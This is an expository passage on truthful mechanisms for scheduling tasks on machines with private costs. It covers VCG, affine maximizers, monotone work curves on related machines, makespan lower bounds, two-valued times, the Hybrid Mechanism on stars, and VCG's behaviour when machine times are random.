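Affine maximizers with $D \ne 0$ have no finite approximation ratio for the makespan. Suppose the surcharge is still 2, machine 1 needs 0.01 hours per task and machine 2 needs 1 hour. Giving both tasks to machine 1 counts as 2.02 and splitting them counts as 1.01, so the buyer splits them and waits 1 hour for work that machine 1 could finish in 0.02 hours. As machine 1's times shrink, the ratio between these two waiting times grows without limit. Dobzinski and Sundararajan proved that every truthful mechanism for two machines with a finite approximation ratio is task-independent, and Christodoulou and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their theorem.

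This also extends the lower bound of 2 from three tasks to two. Suppose both machines need 1 hour for A, and the buyer gives A to machine 1. Now let B take 1 hour on machine 1 and a very long time on machine 2. Any reasonable mechanism gives B to machine 1. A task-independent one also leaves A there, so the project takes 2 hours, when moving A to machine 2 would cut it to 1. If machine 2 gets A at the start, the same argument works with the machines swapped.

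VCG is the only truthful mechanism for two machines that achieves a ratio of 2. Suppose machine 2 needs $t$ hours for A, and machine 1 gets A if its own time for A is below $h$. Suppose also that machine 1 needs just under $h$ hours for A and $t$ hours for B, and that machine 2 can't do B in any reasonable time. Machine 1 then gets both tasks and takes almost $h + t$ hours. Giving A to machine 2 would finish both tasks in $t$ hours, so the ratio exceeds 2 unless $h \le t$. The same example with the machines' roles exchanged shows that $h \ge t$. So $h = t$, and A goes to the faster machine, as in VCG.

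### Three or more machines

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2020), in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, list all truthful allocation rules for two machines, two tasks and non-negative times, without assuming decisiveness. Their list adds looser variants of the two main types and some degenerate rules. They knew of no comparable list for three or more machines.

The obstacle is again that an owner's report can move tasks between the other machines without changing the owner's own tasks. This also breaks the first step of Roberts' proof, because an owner's cost for one allocation can't fall relative to its cost for another that gives it the same tasks.

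Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Vidali give a truthful mechanism that exploits this. Suppose the buyer assigns task A by VCG, and gives task C to machine 1 if it is fastest at C. Otherwise machine 2 gets C if its time for C plus *machine 1's time for A* is at most machine 3's time for C, and machine 3 gets C if not. Suppose machines 1, 2 and 3 need 10, 5 and 6 hours for C, and machines 2 and 3 each need 3 hours for A. If machine 1 reports half an hour for A, machine 2 gets C. If it reports 2 hours, machine 3 gets C. Machine 1 does A for a payment of 3 either way, so its owner has no reason to lie.

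In this mechanism, each owner gets a task when its time for that task is below a threshold set by the other owners' reports. With two machines, such threshold mechanisms are always task-independent, but with three they need not be. Christodoulou and colleagues conjectured in 2008 that, for any number of machines, every decisive truthful mechanism splits the tasks into groups and handles each group with an affine maximizer or a threshold mechanism.

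Kovacs and Vidali, in *A Characterization of n-Player Strongly Monotone Scheduling Mechanisms*, showed that with two tasks and any number of machines, and under extra assumptions that include decisiveness, a truthful mechanism is either task-independent or a *player-grouping minimizer*, a new class that contains the affine maximizers. The proof that no deterministic truthful mechanism beats a ratio of $n$ avoids the need for a general characterisation, which is still missing, by using inputs in which only two machines can sensibly do each task.

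## Agents with one private number: a maximum that works and a sum that fails

The proofs that no payments can minimise the makespan all involve machines that may be fast at one task and slow at another. If machines differ only in overall speed, a truthful mechanism can always find the shortest schedule.

Suppose each task has a size that everybody knows, such as a number of calculations, and machine $i$ needs $t_i$ hours per unit of size. The rate $t_i$ is the owner's only private number. In scheduling theory, these are called *related machines*. Let machine $i$'s work, $W_i$, be the total size of the tasks it gets. The owner's cost is $t_i W_i$.

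Archer and Tardos studied the general class of problems in which an agent's cost is a private rate multiplied by an amount of work. The work can be tasks on a machine, traffic on a network link, or 1 if the buyer hires the agent and 0 if not.

### Work must fall as the reported rate rises

Fix the other owners' reports and draw a graph of owner $i$'s work against the rate $b_i$ that it reports. Archer and Tardos call this the owner's work curve. They proved that an allocation rule has truthful payments exactly when no owner's work curve ever rises. The payments must then have the form

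$$P_i(b) = h_i(b_{-i}) + b_i W_i(b_i) - \int_0^{b_i} W_i(u)\,du,$$

where $W_i(u)$ is the work owner $i$ gets when it reports $u$. As with Groves payments, the buyer is free to choose only $h_i$. Roger Myerson had already found a condition of this kind, as Christodoulou and Kovács (2009) point out in *A deterministic truthful PTAS for scheduling related machines*.

Weak monotonicity prevents the curve from rising. If an owner got $\Delta$ more units of work by reporting $y$ than by reporting a lower rate $x$, the buyer would have to pay at least $y\Delta$ more for the report $y$ to stop an owner with rate $y$ from reporting $x$, but at most $x\Delta$ more to stop an owner with rate $x$ from reporting $y$. No payment can meet both conditions, because $x < y$.

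For the converse, it helps to choose $h_i$ so that an owner without work receives nothing:

$$P_i(b) = b_i W_i(b_i) + \int_{b_i}^{\infty} W_i(u)\,du.$$

The first term refunds the owner's reported cost. The second is the area under the work curve to the right of the reported rate, which is an honest owner's profit.

Suppose an owner with true rate $t$ reports a higher rate $x$. It keeps the area under the curve to the right of $x$. Between $t$ and $x$, it earns a rectangle of width $x - t$ and height $W_i(x)$, because the buyer reimburses its work at rate $x$. An honest report would have earned it the whole area under the curve between $t$ and $x$. The curve never rises, so that area is at least as large as the rectangle, and overstating the rate can't increase the profit.

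If the owner reports a rate $x$ below $t$, it adds the area under the curve between $x$ and $t$ to its profit. But it now makes a loss of $t - x$ on each unit of work, which is a rectangle of width $t - x$ and height $W_i(x)$. The curve lies on or below the top of this rectangle, so the loss is at least as large as the gain. ∎

If the area to the right is infinite, no fixed sum will cover every honest owner's costs. Archer and Tardos give an example. A buyer wants to send as much traffic as possible through a network. Each link's owner privately knows its capacity and bears a cost equal to the share of capacity in use. Truthful payments exist for this rule, but the buyer uses even the tiniest links. A link with reported capacity $1/u$ may carry $1/u$ units, and the area under the curve $1/u$ is infinite. If the buyer ignores links below some very small capacity, the area becomes finite and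 very little traffic is lost.

### Two tasks and one rate

Let the tasks have sizes 2 and 1, and let machine 2 have rate 1, so it would need 3 hours for both. If machine 1 has rate $x$, giving it both tasks takes $3x$ hours, giving it only the larger one takes $\max(2x, 1)$, giving it only the smaller one takes $\max(x, 2)$, and leaving it idle takes 3. The buyer picks the allocation that takes the least time.

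| Machine 1's reported rate | Tasks for machine 1 | Work | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | both | 3 | 4⅓ |
| 1/3 to 1 | the larger | 2 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | the smaller | 1 | 3 |
| Above 3 | none | 0 | 0 |

Machine 1's work falls from 3 to 0 in steps of one unit as its reported rate rises, so truthful payments exist. Suppose its true rate is 0.5 and its owner reports that. The buyer refunds the cost of $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and adds the area under the machine's work curve to the right of 0.5. The curve has height 2 from 0.5 to 1 and height 1 from 1 to 3, so the area is $1 + 2 = 3$. Owner 1 receives 4, spends 1 and earns 3. If the owner reported 0.3, the machine would do both tasks and the owner would earn $4\tfrac13 - 1.5 \approx 2.83$. If the owner reported 2, the machine would do only the smaller task and the owner would earn $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$.

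The payments can also be read as a price list. The buyer pays 3 for the first unit of work, 1 for the second and 1/3 for the third. Each price is the highest rate at which machine 1 would still have got that unit.

The project takes 1 hour because machine 1 does the larger task in that time while machine 2 does the smaller one. VCG would give both tasks to machine 1, the faster machine, and the project would take 1.5 hours.

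In the earlier example with machine 2's times of 60 and 50, the buyer wanted task B done by an owner who needed 20 hours for it but not by one who needed 1 hour. No price for B could achieve this, because any price high enough for the 20-hour owner would also attract the 1-hour owner. This conflict doesn't arise when each owner has only one rate. A faster owner then always needs less money for any extra work, and the shortest schedule never gives it less work than it would give a slower owner in the same position.

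### The shortest schedule on any number of related machines

Archer and Tardos proved that a truthful mechanism can minimise the makespan exactly for any number of related machines. The buyer has to break ties carefully, so it numbers the machines and, among the schedules with the smallest makespan, picks one that gives machine 1 as little work as possible, then machine 2, and so on.

Suppose this rule picks a schedule $S$ that takes $M$ hours, and machine $i$ then reports a higher rate $b'$. No schedule becomes shorter. If $S$ still takes $M$ hours, it is still one of the best, and no new schedule has joined the tie, so the buyer's choice leaves machine $i$'s work as it was. If $S$ now takes longer than $M$, machine $i$ must be the last to finish, after $b'\,W_i(S)$ hours. The buyer's new choice $S'$ can't take longer than $S$ does, so

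$$b'\,W_i(S') \le b'\,W_i(S),$$

and machine $i$'s work has not risen. ∎

The last step divides both sides by $b'$, because a machine that finishes sooner at the same rate must have done less work. A machine with a list of private times has no single rate to divide by. It can finish sooner by swapping tasks, and weak monotonicity may forbid the swap.

Once there are three machines, it matters how the buyer breaks ties between optimal schedules. Suppose all three machines have rate 1 and the tasks have sizes 4, 1 and 1. If machine 3 does the large task, the project takes 4 hours however the buyer shares the small tasks between machines 1 and 2. A buyer who breaks ties carelessly might give machine 1 one small task when it reports a rate of 1 and both when it reports 1.5. Each schedule is optimal, but machine 1's work rises with its reported rate, so no payments could make its owner report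 honestly.

### Doing it fast

Finding the shortest schedule is NP-hard even on related machines, but for any $\varepsilon > 0$, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a schedule within a factor $1 + \varepsilon$ of the shortest. Such a family of algorithms is called a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, or PTAS. The standard schemes are not truthful, because small changes in a reported rate can change an approximate schedule erratically.

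A simple greedy algorithm has the same fault. It assigns tasks from largest to smallest, giving each to the machine that would finish it first. Suppose the tasks have sizes 2, 1.1 and 1.1, and two machines have almost equal rates. The slightly faster machine gets the task of size 2 and the slower one gets the other two, so the slower machine does 2.2 units of work and the faster one only 2.

Archer and Tardos solved this with a randomised algorithm. It calculates a schedule in which machines can share tasks and a machine's share of the work always falls when its reported rate rises. It then gives each shared task to one machine at random, with probabilities equal to the machines' shares of that task. Each machine's expected work equals its work in the shared schedule, so every owner maximises expected profit by reporting honestly. The makespan is at most 3 times the best possible, whatever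 the random draws. They also showed that the payments exceed the owners' costs by at most a logarithmic factor, unless one machine has most of the total processing power.

*Truthful Approximation Schemes for Single-Parameter Agents* (Dhangwatnotai, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011; first presented in 2008) reduced this factor to $1 + \varepsilon$. In this mechanism, the buyer starts with a list of ways to divide the tasks into $n$ bundles, made without using the reported speeds. For each division, the buyer assigns the largest bundle to the fastest machine, the next largest to the next fastest, and so on. The buyer then picks the division with the shortest makespan, breaking ties by an order fixed in advance.

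They proved that work falls as the reported rate rises for any such list. This resembles the one safe shortcut for VCG, searching exactly over a list of allocations fixed beforehand. The hard part was finding a list that was short enough to search quickly but still contained a good schedule for every combination of speeds. They did this by averaging the sizes of similar tasks and letting machines share some tasks, then undoing both steps at random. Because of this randomness, owners had a guarantee only on average over the random draws.

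Christodoulou and Kovács removed the randomness to give a deterministic truthful PTAS. The best factor for a fast deterministic mechanism had been 2.8. They use exact task sizes instead of rounding similar tasks to a common size, and they fix the order in which similar tasks go to the machines. They use the tiniest tasks to fill up the fastest machines. *A unified approach to truthful scheduling on related machines* (Epstein, Levin and van Stee, 2012) extended the result to other goals, such as maximising the smallest load.

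Even without private information, no polynomial-time algorithm can do better than a PTAS here unless P = NP. So on related machines, requiring honest reports does not make the schedule worse, whether or not the buyer has unlimited computing power.

### Buying the path whose dearest edge is cheapest

The same theorem helps a buyer who needs a path through a network, as in the earlier example, but wants to minimise the largest cost any one owner bears instead of the total cost. Each link, or edge, again has its own owner. Suppose there are two paths with two edges each.

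| | Edge costs | Sum | Dearest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 1 and 5 | **6** | 5 |
| Path 2 | 4 and 4 | 8 | **4** |

VCG buys path 1. The min-max rule buys path 2, and truthful payments exist for it because an owner whose edge is not on the chosen path can't win by reporting a higher cost. The higher report leaves the chosen path's maximum cost unchanged and can't lower any other path's, so the buyer keeps its choice.

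An edge is either on the path or not, so each work curve has a single step from 1 to 0, and the payment formula gives the cost at which the step occurs. Either owner on path 2 could have reported any cost up to 5 without making path 1 the better choice, so the buyer pays 5 for each edge, 10 in total. For path 1, VCG would pay $8 - 5 = 3$ for the cheap edge and $8 - 1 = 7$ for the expensive one, also 10 in total.

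This works because each owner has one edge. *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate* (Leucci, Mamageishvili and Penna, 2017) studies $n$ owners who can each have several edges, with a private cost for each edge. The goal is again a path that minimises the largest cost borne by one owner. The paper proves that no truthful mechanism has an approximation ratio below $n$, which is the ratio VCG achieves.

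The network is a chain of sections, and in each section the buyer chooses one of $n$ parallel routes. Each owner has the only costly edge on one route and an edge of almost no cost on each of the others. If there are three owners and 300 sections, and every costly edge costs 1, some owner, say owner 1, must bear the cost of at least 100 sections. For each of the other two owners in turn, we reduce the costs of their chosen edges almost to zero and slightly raise the costs of their other edges. By the consequence of weak monotonicity used in the proof of the lower bound of 2, each owner must keep the same edges.

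Owner 1 therefore still bears a cost of about 100, although the three owners could share those sections and bear about 34 each. With more sections, the ratio between these two costs approaches 3.

Choosing a route in each section is much like assigning a task to a machine, except that edges of almost no cost ensure that every route contains an edge of every owner. If one owner's chosen edges stay the same, so does the whole path. In scheduling, tasks can move between the other machines while one machine keeps the same tasks, which is why the same bound for scheduling was not proved until 2023.

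### A sum that truthful mechanisms can't minimise

Now suppose customers are waiting for the tasks, and some customers matter more than others. The buyer gives each task a publicly known weight, multiplies it by the task's completion time, and wants to minimise the total, called the *weighted sum of completion times*. Archer and Tardos proved that even on related machines, no truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below $2/\sqrt3 \approx 1.155$ for this objective, however much computing power the buyer has.

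An example needs only two tasks and two machines. The small task has size 1 and importance 1, and the large task has size 1.1 and importance 0.4. Machine 1 has rate 1. The table gives the objective for two possible rates of machine 2. When one machine does both tasks, it does the small one first, which is the better order.

| Machine 2's tasks | Machine 2's work | Objective if its rate is 1.4 | Objective if its rate is 0.7 |
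|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| The small task | 1 | 1.84 | **1.14** |
| The large task | 1.1 | **1.62** | 1.31 |
| Both | 2.1 | 2.58 | 1.29 |

The small task matters more, so the faster machine should do it. At a rate of 1.4, machine 2 is the slower machine and should do the large task, which is 1.1 units of work. At a rate of 0.7, it is the faster machine and should do the small task, which is 1 unit. The best rule therefore gives machine 2 less work when it speeds up, so no payments can make its owner report its rate honestly.

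A truthful mechanism cannot pick the best schedule at both rates. If it picks the best schedule at rate 1.4, it must give machine 2 at least 1.1 units of work at rate 0.7, where the objective is then at least 1.29, 13% above the optimum of 1.14. If it doesn't pick the best schedule at rate 1.4, the objective at that rate is at least 1.84, 14% above the optimum of 1.62.

Archer and Tardos get the exact bound by adjusting the numbers. Let the large task have size $p > 1$ and importance $v$, with $pv < 1$, and let machine 2's two rates be $1 + v$ and $1/(1+v)$. The mechanism then misses by a factor of at least

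$$\frac{1 + v + pv}{1 + pv(1+v)}$$

at one of the two rates. As $p$ falls towards 1, the best choice of $v$ approaches $(\sqrt3 - 1)/2 \approx 0.37$, and the factor approaches $2/\sqrt3$. The size $p$ has to stay above 1, because if the tasks were equally large, swapping them would not change anyone's work.

The conflict disappears if all tasks are equally important. Archer and Tardos found that a simple known algorithm minimises the unweighted sum of completion times on related machines and has work curves that fall to zero, so a truthful mechanism can use it.

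### Whose costs the buyer adds up

VCG payments don't help here, because the weighted sum of completion times adds up the customers' waiting, while an owner's cost depends only on how long its machine runs.

A buyer can include some costs that fall on others. In one problem that Archer and Tardos consider, the buyer chooses which facilities to open, and each facility's owner has a private cost of opening. The buyer minimises these costs plus the cost of transporting goods to customers. The transport costs are public and don't depend on the owners' reports, so they act as a surcharge on each outcome. The customers' waiting times, however, depend on the owners' private rates.

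One private number also gives the buyer more choice among sums. If $c_i$ is any increasing function for each owner, and $d(a)$ is a public cost for each outcome $a$, the buyer can truthfully minimise

$$d(a) + \sum_i c_i(b_i)\, W_i(a).$$

Raising owner $i$'s reported rate only increases the weight on that owner's work, so the best outcome can't give that owner more work, as long as the buyer breaks ties consistently. For instance, the buyer could weight each owner's work by the square of the reported rate. When agents can have any preferences, Roberts' theorem allows only weights that don't depend on the reports.

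The table shows the best guarantees that deterministic truthful mechanisms with unlimited computing power can give.

| Objective | One private rate per owner | A private list of times per owner |
|---|---|---|
| Total machine time | exact | exact |
| Makespan | exact | no ratio below $n$ |
| Weighted sum of completion times | no ratio below 1.155 | no ratio below 1.155 |

The last bound carries over from rates to lists because a mechanism for lists must also be truthful when the machines differ only in speed. For total machine time, the payment adds the rest of the buyer's sum to each owner's own cost, so VCG works however many private numbers an owner has. For the makespan, what a truthful mechanism can achieve depends on how an owner's costs can change.

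### Two possible times per task

Lavi and Swamy studied the case in which each task is either short or long on each machine, taking $L$ hours if short and $H$ hours if long, with $L < H$. This case lies between a single rate and an unrestricted list. A machine may still be fast at some tasks and slow at others, and the earlier example with seven tasks showed that this rules out any ratio below 11/10.

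Their own mechanism achieves a ratio of 2 in three steps:

1. The buyer looks for a time limit $T$, which must be a multiple of $L$ and at least $H$. For each candidate, it works out how many tasks it could place on machines where they are short without any machine exceeding $T$. It counts $L$ hours for each of these tasks and $H$ hours for each of the rest, and takes the smallest $T$ for which the total is at most $nT$.
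2. It places as many short tasks as possible within this limit. It does so evenly, so that cutting every machine off at any earlier time would still leave as many short tasks as anyone could place by then.
3. It gives each remaining task to the machine with the smallest load at that moment.

The ratio of 2 follows from comparing the mechanism's makespan with the best makespan, $M$. If $M$ is below $H$, every task in the best schedule is short, and the evenness in step 2 ensures that the mechanism also finishes by $M$. If $M$ is at least $H$, the limit $T$ is at most $M + L$, so the short tasks alone finish within $2M$. Step 3 adds each long task to the least loaded machine, whose load is at most the average. That average is at most $M$. If $T$ is at most $M$, this holds because step 1 chooses $T$ to keep the average load at or below $T$. If $T$ is above $M$, it holds because the mechanism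 has placed at least as many short tasks as the best schedule does, so its total load is no larger. The long task adds $H$, which is at most $M$, so the machine finishes within $2M$.

On the seven tasks, with $L = 2$ and $H = 5$, the mechanism comes close to the best schedule. When tasks 1 to 5 are short on both machines and tasks 6 and 7 are long on both, it takes 11 hours, while the best schedule takes 10. If machine 2's times change so that tasks 6 and 7 are short on it and tasks 1 to 5 are long, the mechanism takes 10 hours and the best schedule takes 9.

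This mechanism does worse on the running example. Suppose everybody knew that each task takes either 10 or 11 hours. Both tasks take 10 hours on machine 1 and 11 on machine 2. The limit is 20 hours, the smallest multiple of 10 that is at least 11, so both tasks fit on machine 1. The project takes 20 hours, as under VCG, when 11 are possible. If the two times were 100 and 101, the ratio would be $200/101$, so the analysis can't be used to prove a guarantee better than 2 for this mechanism.

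The payments give each honest owner a profit of $H - L$ for every additional short task that its machine makes possible. To count these tasks, the buyer compares the number of short tasks it can place within a limit with the number it could place if every task were long on that machine. The limit is the one the buyer would have set if all tasks had been short on that machine, so the owner's report can't affect it. In the running example, owner 1 makes two more short tasks possible and earns $2 \times 1 = 2$, the same as under VCG. Lavi and Swamy note that it would have been hard to guess these payments before proving cycle monotonicity.

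The deterministic mechanism requires all tasks to have the same short time and the same long time. If these times differ between tasks, Lavi and Swamy's method can turn any algorithm with ratio $c$ into a randomised mechanism with ratio $3c$, in which each owner maximises expected profit by being honest. Leucci and colleagues report that Yu later extended the two-valued results to times that fall into two ranges, provided the ranges are far enough apart.

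*Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026) still cites the factor of 2 for tasks with two common times.

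## How far VCG's outcome is from the smallest maximum

When times can be any numbers, a buyer who wants the project finished early can still use VCG, which gives each task to the fastest machine. In the running example, the project then takes 20 hours, though 11 is possible.

### The factor of n

Nisan and Ronen proved that VCG's makespan is never more than $n$ times the best. Let $W$ be the sum of the fastest times, one for each task. VCG uses $W$ hours of machine time in total, and no machine's load can exceed the total, so VCG's makespan is at most $W$. Now take the best schedule, with makespan $M$. It also uses at least $W$ hours in total, because no machine beats the fastest time for any task. But it has only $n$ machines, each working at most $M$ hours, so $W \le nM$. VCG's makespan is therefore at most $nM$. ∎

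Li (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, gives a simple case that comes as close to $n$ as we like. There are $n$ tasks, and each takes 1 hour on machine 1 and $1 + \varepsilon$ hours on any other machine. With 10 machines and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loads are:

| | Machine 1 | Each other machine | Total | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 10 | 0 | **10** | 10 |
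| One task per machine | 1 | 1.01 | 10.09 | **1.01** |

VCG uses 0.09 fewer hours of machine time but finishes almost 9 hours later. Its finishing time is $10/1.01 \approx 9.9$ times the smallest possible. In general the ratio is $n/(1+\varepsilon)$, which approaches $n$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

The ratio can be near $n$ only if one machine is the fastest at almost all the work and the others are nearly as fast. If VCG's busiest machine did only a fifth of the total work, the same proof would give a factor of $n/5$. If the other machines took 5 hours per task in the example, the best schedule would put five tasks on machine 1 and take 5 hours, so VCG's ratio would be 2.

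Christodoulou and colleagues proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a worst-case ratio smaller than $n$. Mechanisms that use random choice can only bring the ratio down to about half of $n$.

### One scale from the sum to the maximum

The sum and the maximum are the two ends of a family of objectives. For loads $L_1, \ldots, L_n$ and a number $p \ge 1$, the $L_p$ norm is

$$\|L\|_p = \Big(\sum_i L_i^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

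At $p = 1$ the norm is the sum of the loads. As $p$ grows, the norm gives more weight to the largest load. It always lies between the largest load and $n^{1/p}$ times that load. Since $n^{1/p}$ approaches 1 as $p$ goes to infinity, the norm approaches the largest load, which is the makespan.

In the running example, giving both tasks to machine 1 has a norm of 20 for every $p$. Splitting them has a norm of 21 at $p = 1$ and $\sqrt{10^2 + 11^2} \approx 14.9$ at $p = 2$. The split has the smaller norm once $p$ exceeds about 1.08.

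VCG's worst-case ratio for the $L_p$ norm is $n^{1-1/p}$. The proof extends the one for the makespan and uses two standard inequalities, which hold for any non-negative loads:

$$\|L\|_p \;\le\; \sum_i L_i \;\le\; n^{1-1/p}\, \|L\|_p.$$

The left one holds because raising a sum to the power $p$ gives at least the sum of the $p$-th powers. The right one holds because the average of the $p$-th powers is at least the $p$-th power of the average. Let $V$ be VCG's loads and $X$ the loads with the smallest $L_p$ norm. Then

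$$\|V\|_p \;\le\; \sum_i V_i \;\le\; \sum_i X_i \;\le\; n^{1-1/p}\, \|X\|_p.$$

The middle step is the only one that uses VCG, which has the smallest sum. ∎

The same bad case shows that the factor can't be smaller. VCG's loads there are $n$ and a row of zeros, so their norm is $n$ for every $p$. Giving each machine one task has a norm of at most $(1+\varepsilon)\, n^{1/p}$, so the ratio is at least $n^{1-1/p}/(1+\varepsilon)$. With 10 machines and $\varepsilon = 0.01$:

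| $p$ | VCG's norm | Best norm | Ratio | $10^{1-1/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 4.68 | 2.14 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.19 | 3.13 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.79 | 5.57 | 5.62 |
| ∞ | 10 | 1.01 | 9.90 | 10 |

VCG is exact only at $p = 1$. For any larger $p$, the factor grows without limit as the number of machines increases, though slowly if $p$ is close to 1. At $p = 1.1$, the factor is 1.23 for 10 machines and 1.87 for 1,000.

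### When each task suits only two machines

Truthful mechanisms can do much better than VCG if the buyer knows that only certain machines can sensibly do each task. *Truthful allocation in graphs and hypergraphs* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2021) studies the case where only two machines can do each task. We can draw each machine as a dot and each task as a line joining the two machines that can do it.

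The simplest drawing is a star. The root is a general machine that can do every task, and each task has its own leaf, a specialist machine that can do only that task. Suppose each of nine tasks takes 1 hour on the root and 1.01 hours on its leaf. VCG gives every task to the root, which takes 9 hours to finish them.

Their *Hybrid Mechanism* chooses the set $T$ of tasks for the root that minimises

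$$r(T) + \max_{i \notin T} \ell_i,$$

where $r(T)$ is the root's time for $T$ and $\ell_i$ is the leaf's time for task $i$. VCG would add up the leaves' times here, and the Hybrid Mechanism takes their maximum. In the example, giving all the tasks to the leaves scores 1.01, giving them all to the root scores 9, and anything in between scores at least 2.01. The leaves get the tasks and the project takes 1.01 hours.

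The root's owner has a list of private times, and the buyer pays the owner, as in VCG, a constant minus the largest leaf time. The buyer's score is the root's cost plus the largest leaf time, so the owner's utility is the constant minus the score. The same method failed for the makespan, $\max(r(T), \max \ell_i)$, because the makespan does not include the root's cost as a separate term.

A leaf's owner has only one private number, so truthful payments exist as long as a higher report never wins the task. Raising $\ell_i$ can only worsen the scores of allocations that leave task $i$ on its leaf, so the buyer never responds by moving the task there. The buyer pays each leaf the highest time it could have reported and still kept its task, which is 2.01 in the example.

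The Hybrid Mechanism's makespan is at most twice the smallest possible. The larger of two non-negative numbers is at most their sum, and the sum is at most twice the larger. So the mechanism's makespan is at most its score, which is at most the score of the schedule with the smallest makespan, which is at most twice that makespan.

With $n$ machines, any mechanism that minimises a weighted sum of the machines' times, including VCG, will on some inputs take at least $\sqrt{n-1}$ times as long as necessary, with or without surcharges. For example, suppose each of nine tasks takes 20 minutes on a root machine or 1 hour on its own leaf machine. If the mechanism gives every task to the root, the project takes 3 hours when it could take 1. If it leaves some task on its leaf, suppose every other task's time then falls to zero on the machine that has it. No task moves, so the leaf still works for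 1 hour on a task that the root could do in 20 minutes. In both cases the project takes three times as long as necessary.

This argument doesn't apply to the Hybrid Mechanism, because one leaf's report can change who does another leaf's task. Suppose the root needs 10 hours for task 1 and 1 hour for task 2, and leaf 2 needs 4 hours for task 2. Leaf 1 does task 1 whether it reports 5 hours or 2 hours. If it reports 5, leaf 2 does task 2, since its 4 hours don't raise the maximum. If it reports 2, the root does task 2.

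No deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a maximum cost below twice the smallest possible maximum on stars of every size. In one star, the root needs 1, 2 and 4 hours for three tasks, and the leaves need 2, 4 and 8 hours for the same tasks.

- If the root gets all three, it takes 7 hours, when it could do only the last one and finish everything in 4.
- Otherwise some task is on its leaf. Take the longest such task, cut the root's times for its own tasks to zero and raise its other times slightly. By weak monotonicity the root keeps the same tasks. The leaf takes twice as long as the root would, and moving that one task would roughly halve the makespan.

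Longer lists that keep doubling push the ratio in the first case from 7/4 towards 2.

For other drawings, the buyer divides the lines into stars before seeing any reports and runs the Hybrid Mechanism on each star separately, so an owner's reports about one star can't affect another. The factor is at most twice the largest number of stars that any machine belongs to. This gives 4 for trees, because each machine need only be the root of one star and a leaf of another, and 8 for any drawing whose lines don't cross. For trees, Christodoulou and colleagues also prove that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee less than 2.618. If $k$ general machines can do every task and each task also has a specialist, a version of the mechanism achieves a factor of $k+1$. The method does badly when every pair of machines shares a task, or when many tasks join the same pair.

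The Hybrid Mechanism also works along the whole $L_p$ scale. The buyer replaces the maximum of the leaves' times by their $L_p$ norm and chooses $T$ to minimise

$$r(T) + \Big(\sum_{i \notin T} \ell_i^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

This mechanism is VCG at $p = 1$ and becomes the mechanism above as $p \to \infty$. Its factor on stars is $2^{1-1/p}$, and no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a smaller factor on stars of every size. At $p = 2$ the factor is 1.41, whereas VCG's ratio on the nine one-hour tasks is 2.97.

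This lower bound also applies to unrelated machines, because a star is the special case in which the other machines are too slow to be useful. With enough machines, no deterministic truthful mechanism is exact for any $p$ above 1. Below 1, the formula gives a lower value when work is concentrated on a few machines, and exactness fails there too. At $p = 1/2$, the Hybrid Mechanism has a factor of 2, and no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a factor below 1.618.

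### Machines that look alike beforehand

VCG's bad case needs one machine that is slightly faster at every task, which is unlikely if nothing distinguishes the machines in advance. In *The VCG Mechanism for Bayesian Scheduling*, Giannakopoulos and Kyropoulou (2015) assume that the times for a task are independent draws from the same distribution on every machine, though different tasks may have different distributions. They find that the ratio of VCG's expected makespan to that of the best schedule is of order $\ln n / \ln\ln n$, far below $n$. The buyer doesn't need to know the distributions, because VCG doesn't use them.

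Under this assumption, each task's fastest machine is equally likely to be any of the $n$. VCG therefore assigns tasks to machines at random, like balls thrown into bins, and some machine will get more than its share. To find the worst case, keep each task's fastest time and lower its time on every other machine to match. VCG's expected makespan stays the same, and the best schedule can only get shorter. We can also lengthen tasks on any underused machine until the best schedule keeps all the machines equally busy, say for 1 hour each. No task then takes more than 1 hour, and VCG's expected makespan is longest when the work is divided into the largest possible tasks, which are $n$ tasks of 1 hour each.

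VCG's ratio is therefore at most the expected number of balls in the fullest bin when $n$ balls land at random in $n$ bins. For 10 machines this bound is about 2.75, compared with the worst-case factor of 10.

The ratio stops growing with $n$ under stronger assumptions. Suppose all the times, for all tasks and machines, are independent draws from one continuous distribution with a *monotone hazard rate*. This means that the chance of an unfinished task finishing in the next moment never falls as time passes, as with uniform, normal and exponential distributions. VCG's ratio is then at most

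$$2\Big(1 + \frac{n \ln n}{m}\Big),$$

which is at most 4 once there are $n \ln n$ tasks, or 24 tasks for 10 machines. With at least $n^2$ tasks it is at most $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$. For exponential times, or uniform times between 0 and 1, it is at most 4 for any number of tasks.

Random times alone aren't enough for these results. If machine 1's times are drawn from a narrow range just below 1 and the other machines' times from a narrow range around 1, VCG gives every task to machine 1 and the ratio is close to $n$ again.

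### Capping the number of tasks per machine

Chawla, Hartline and colleagues had earlier tried to prevent the pile-up directly in *Prior-Independent Mechanisms for Scheduling* (2013). Their *bounded overload* mechanism minimises total machine time among the allocations that give no machine more than 7 times the average number of tasks. It is truthful, like any exact search over a fixed list of allocations.

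Under the cap, a task may go to its second or third choice of machine. They show that a task rarely falls far down its list, since at most one machine in seven can be full. Again assuming that the machines look alike beforehand, they prove that the expected makespan is at most $200\,m/n$ times the best possible with half as many machines. With monotone hazard rates, it is at most $800\,m/n$ times the best possible with all the machines.

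If there are as many tasks as machines, the factor is 800 however many machines there are. VCG's factor keeps growing, but so slowly that the advantage of a constant factor is purely theoretical. If $10^{80}$ balls landed at random in $10^{80}$ bins, the fullest bin would hold fewer than 60.

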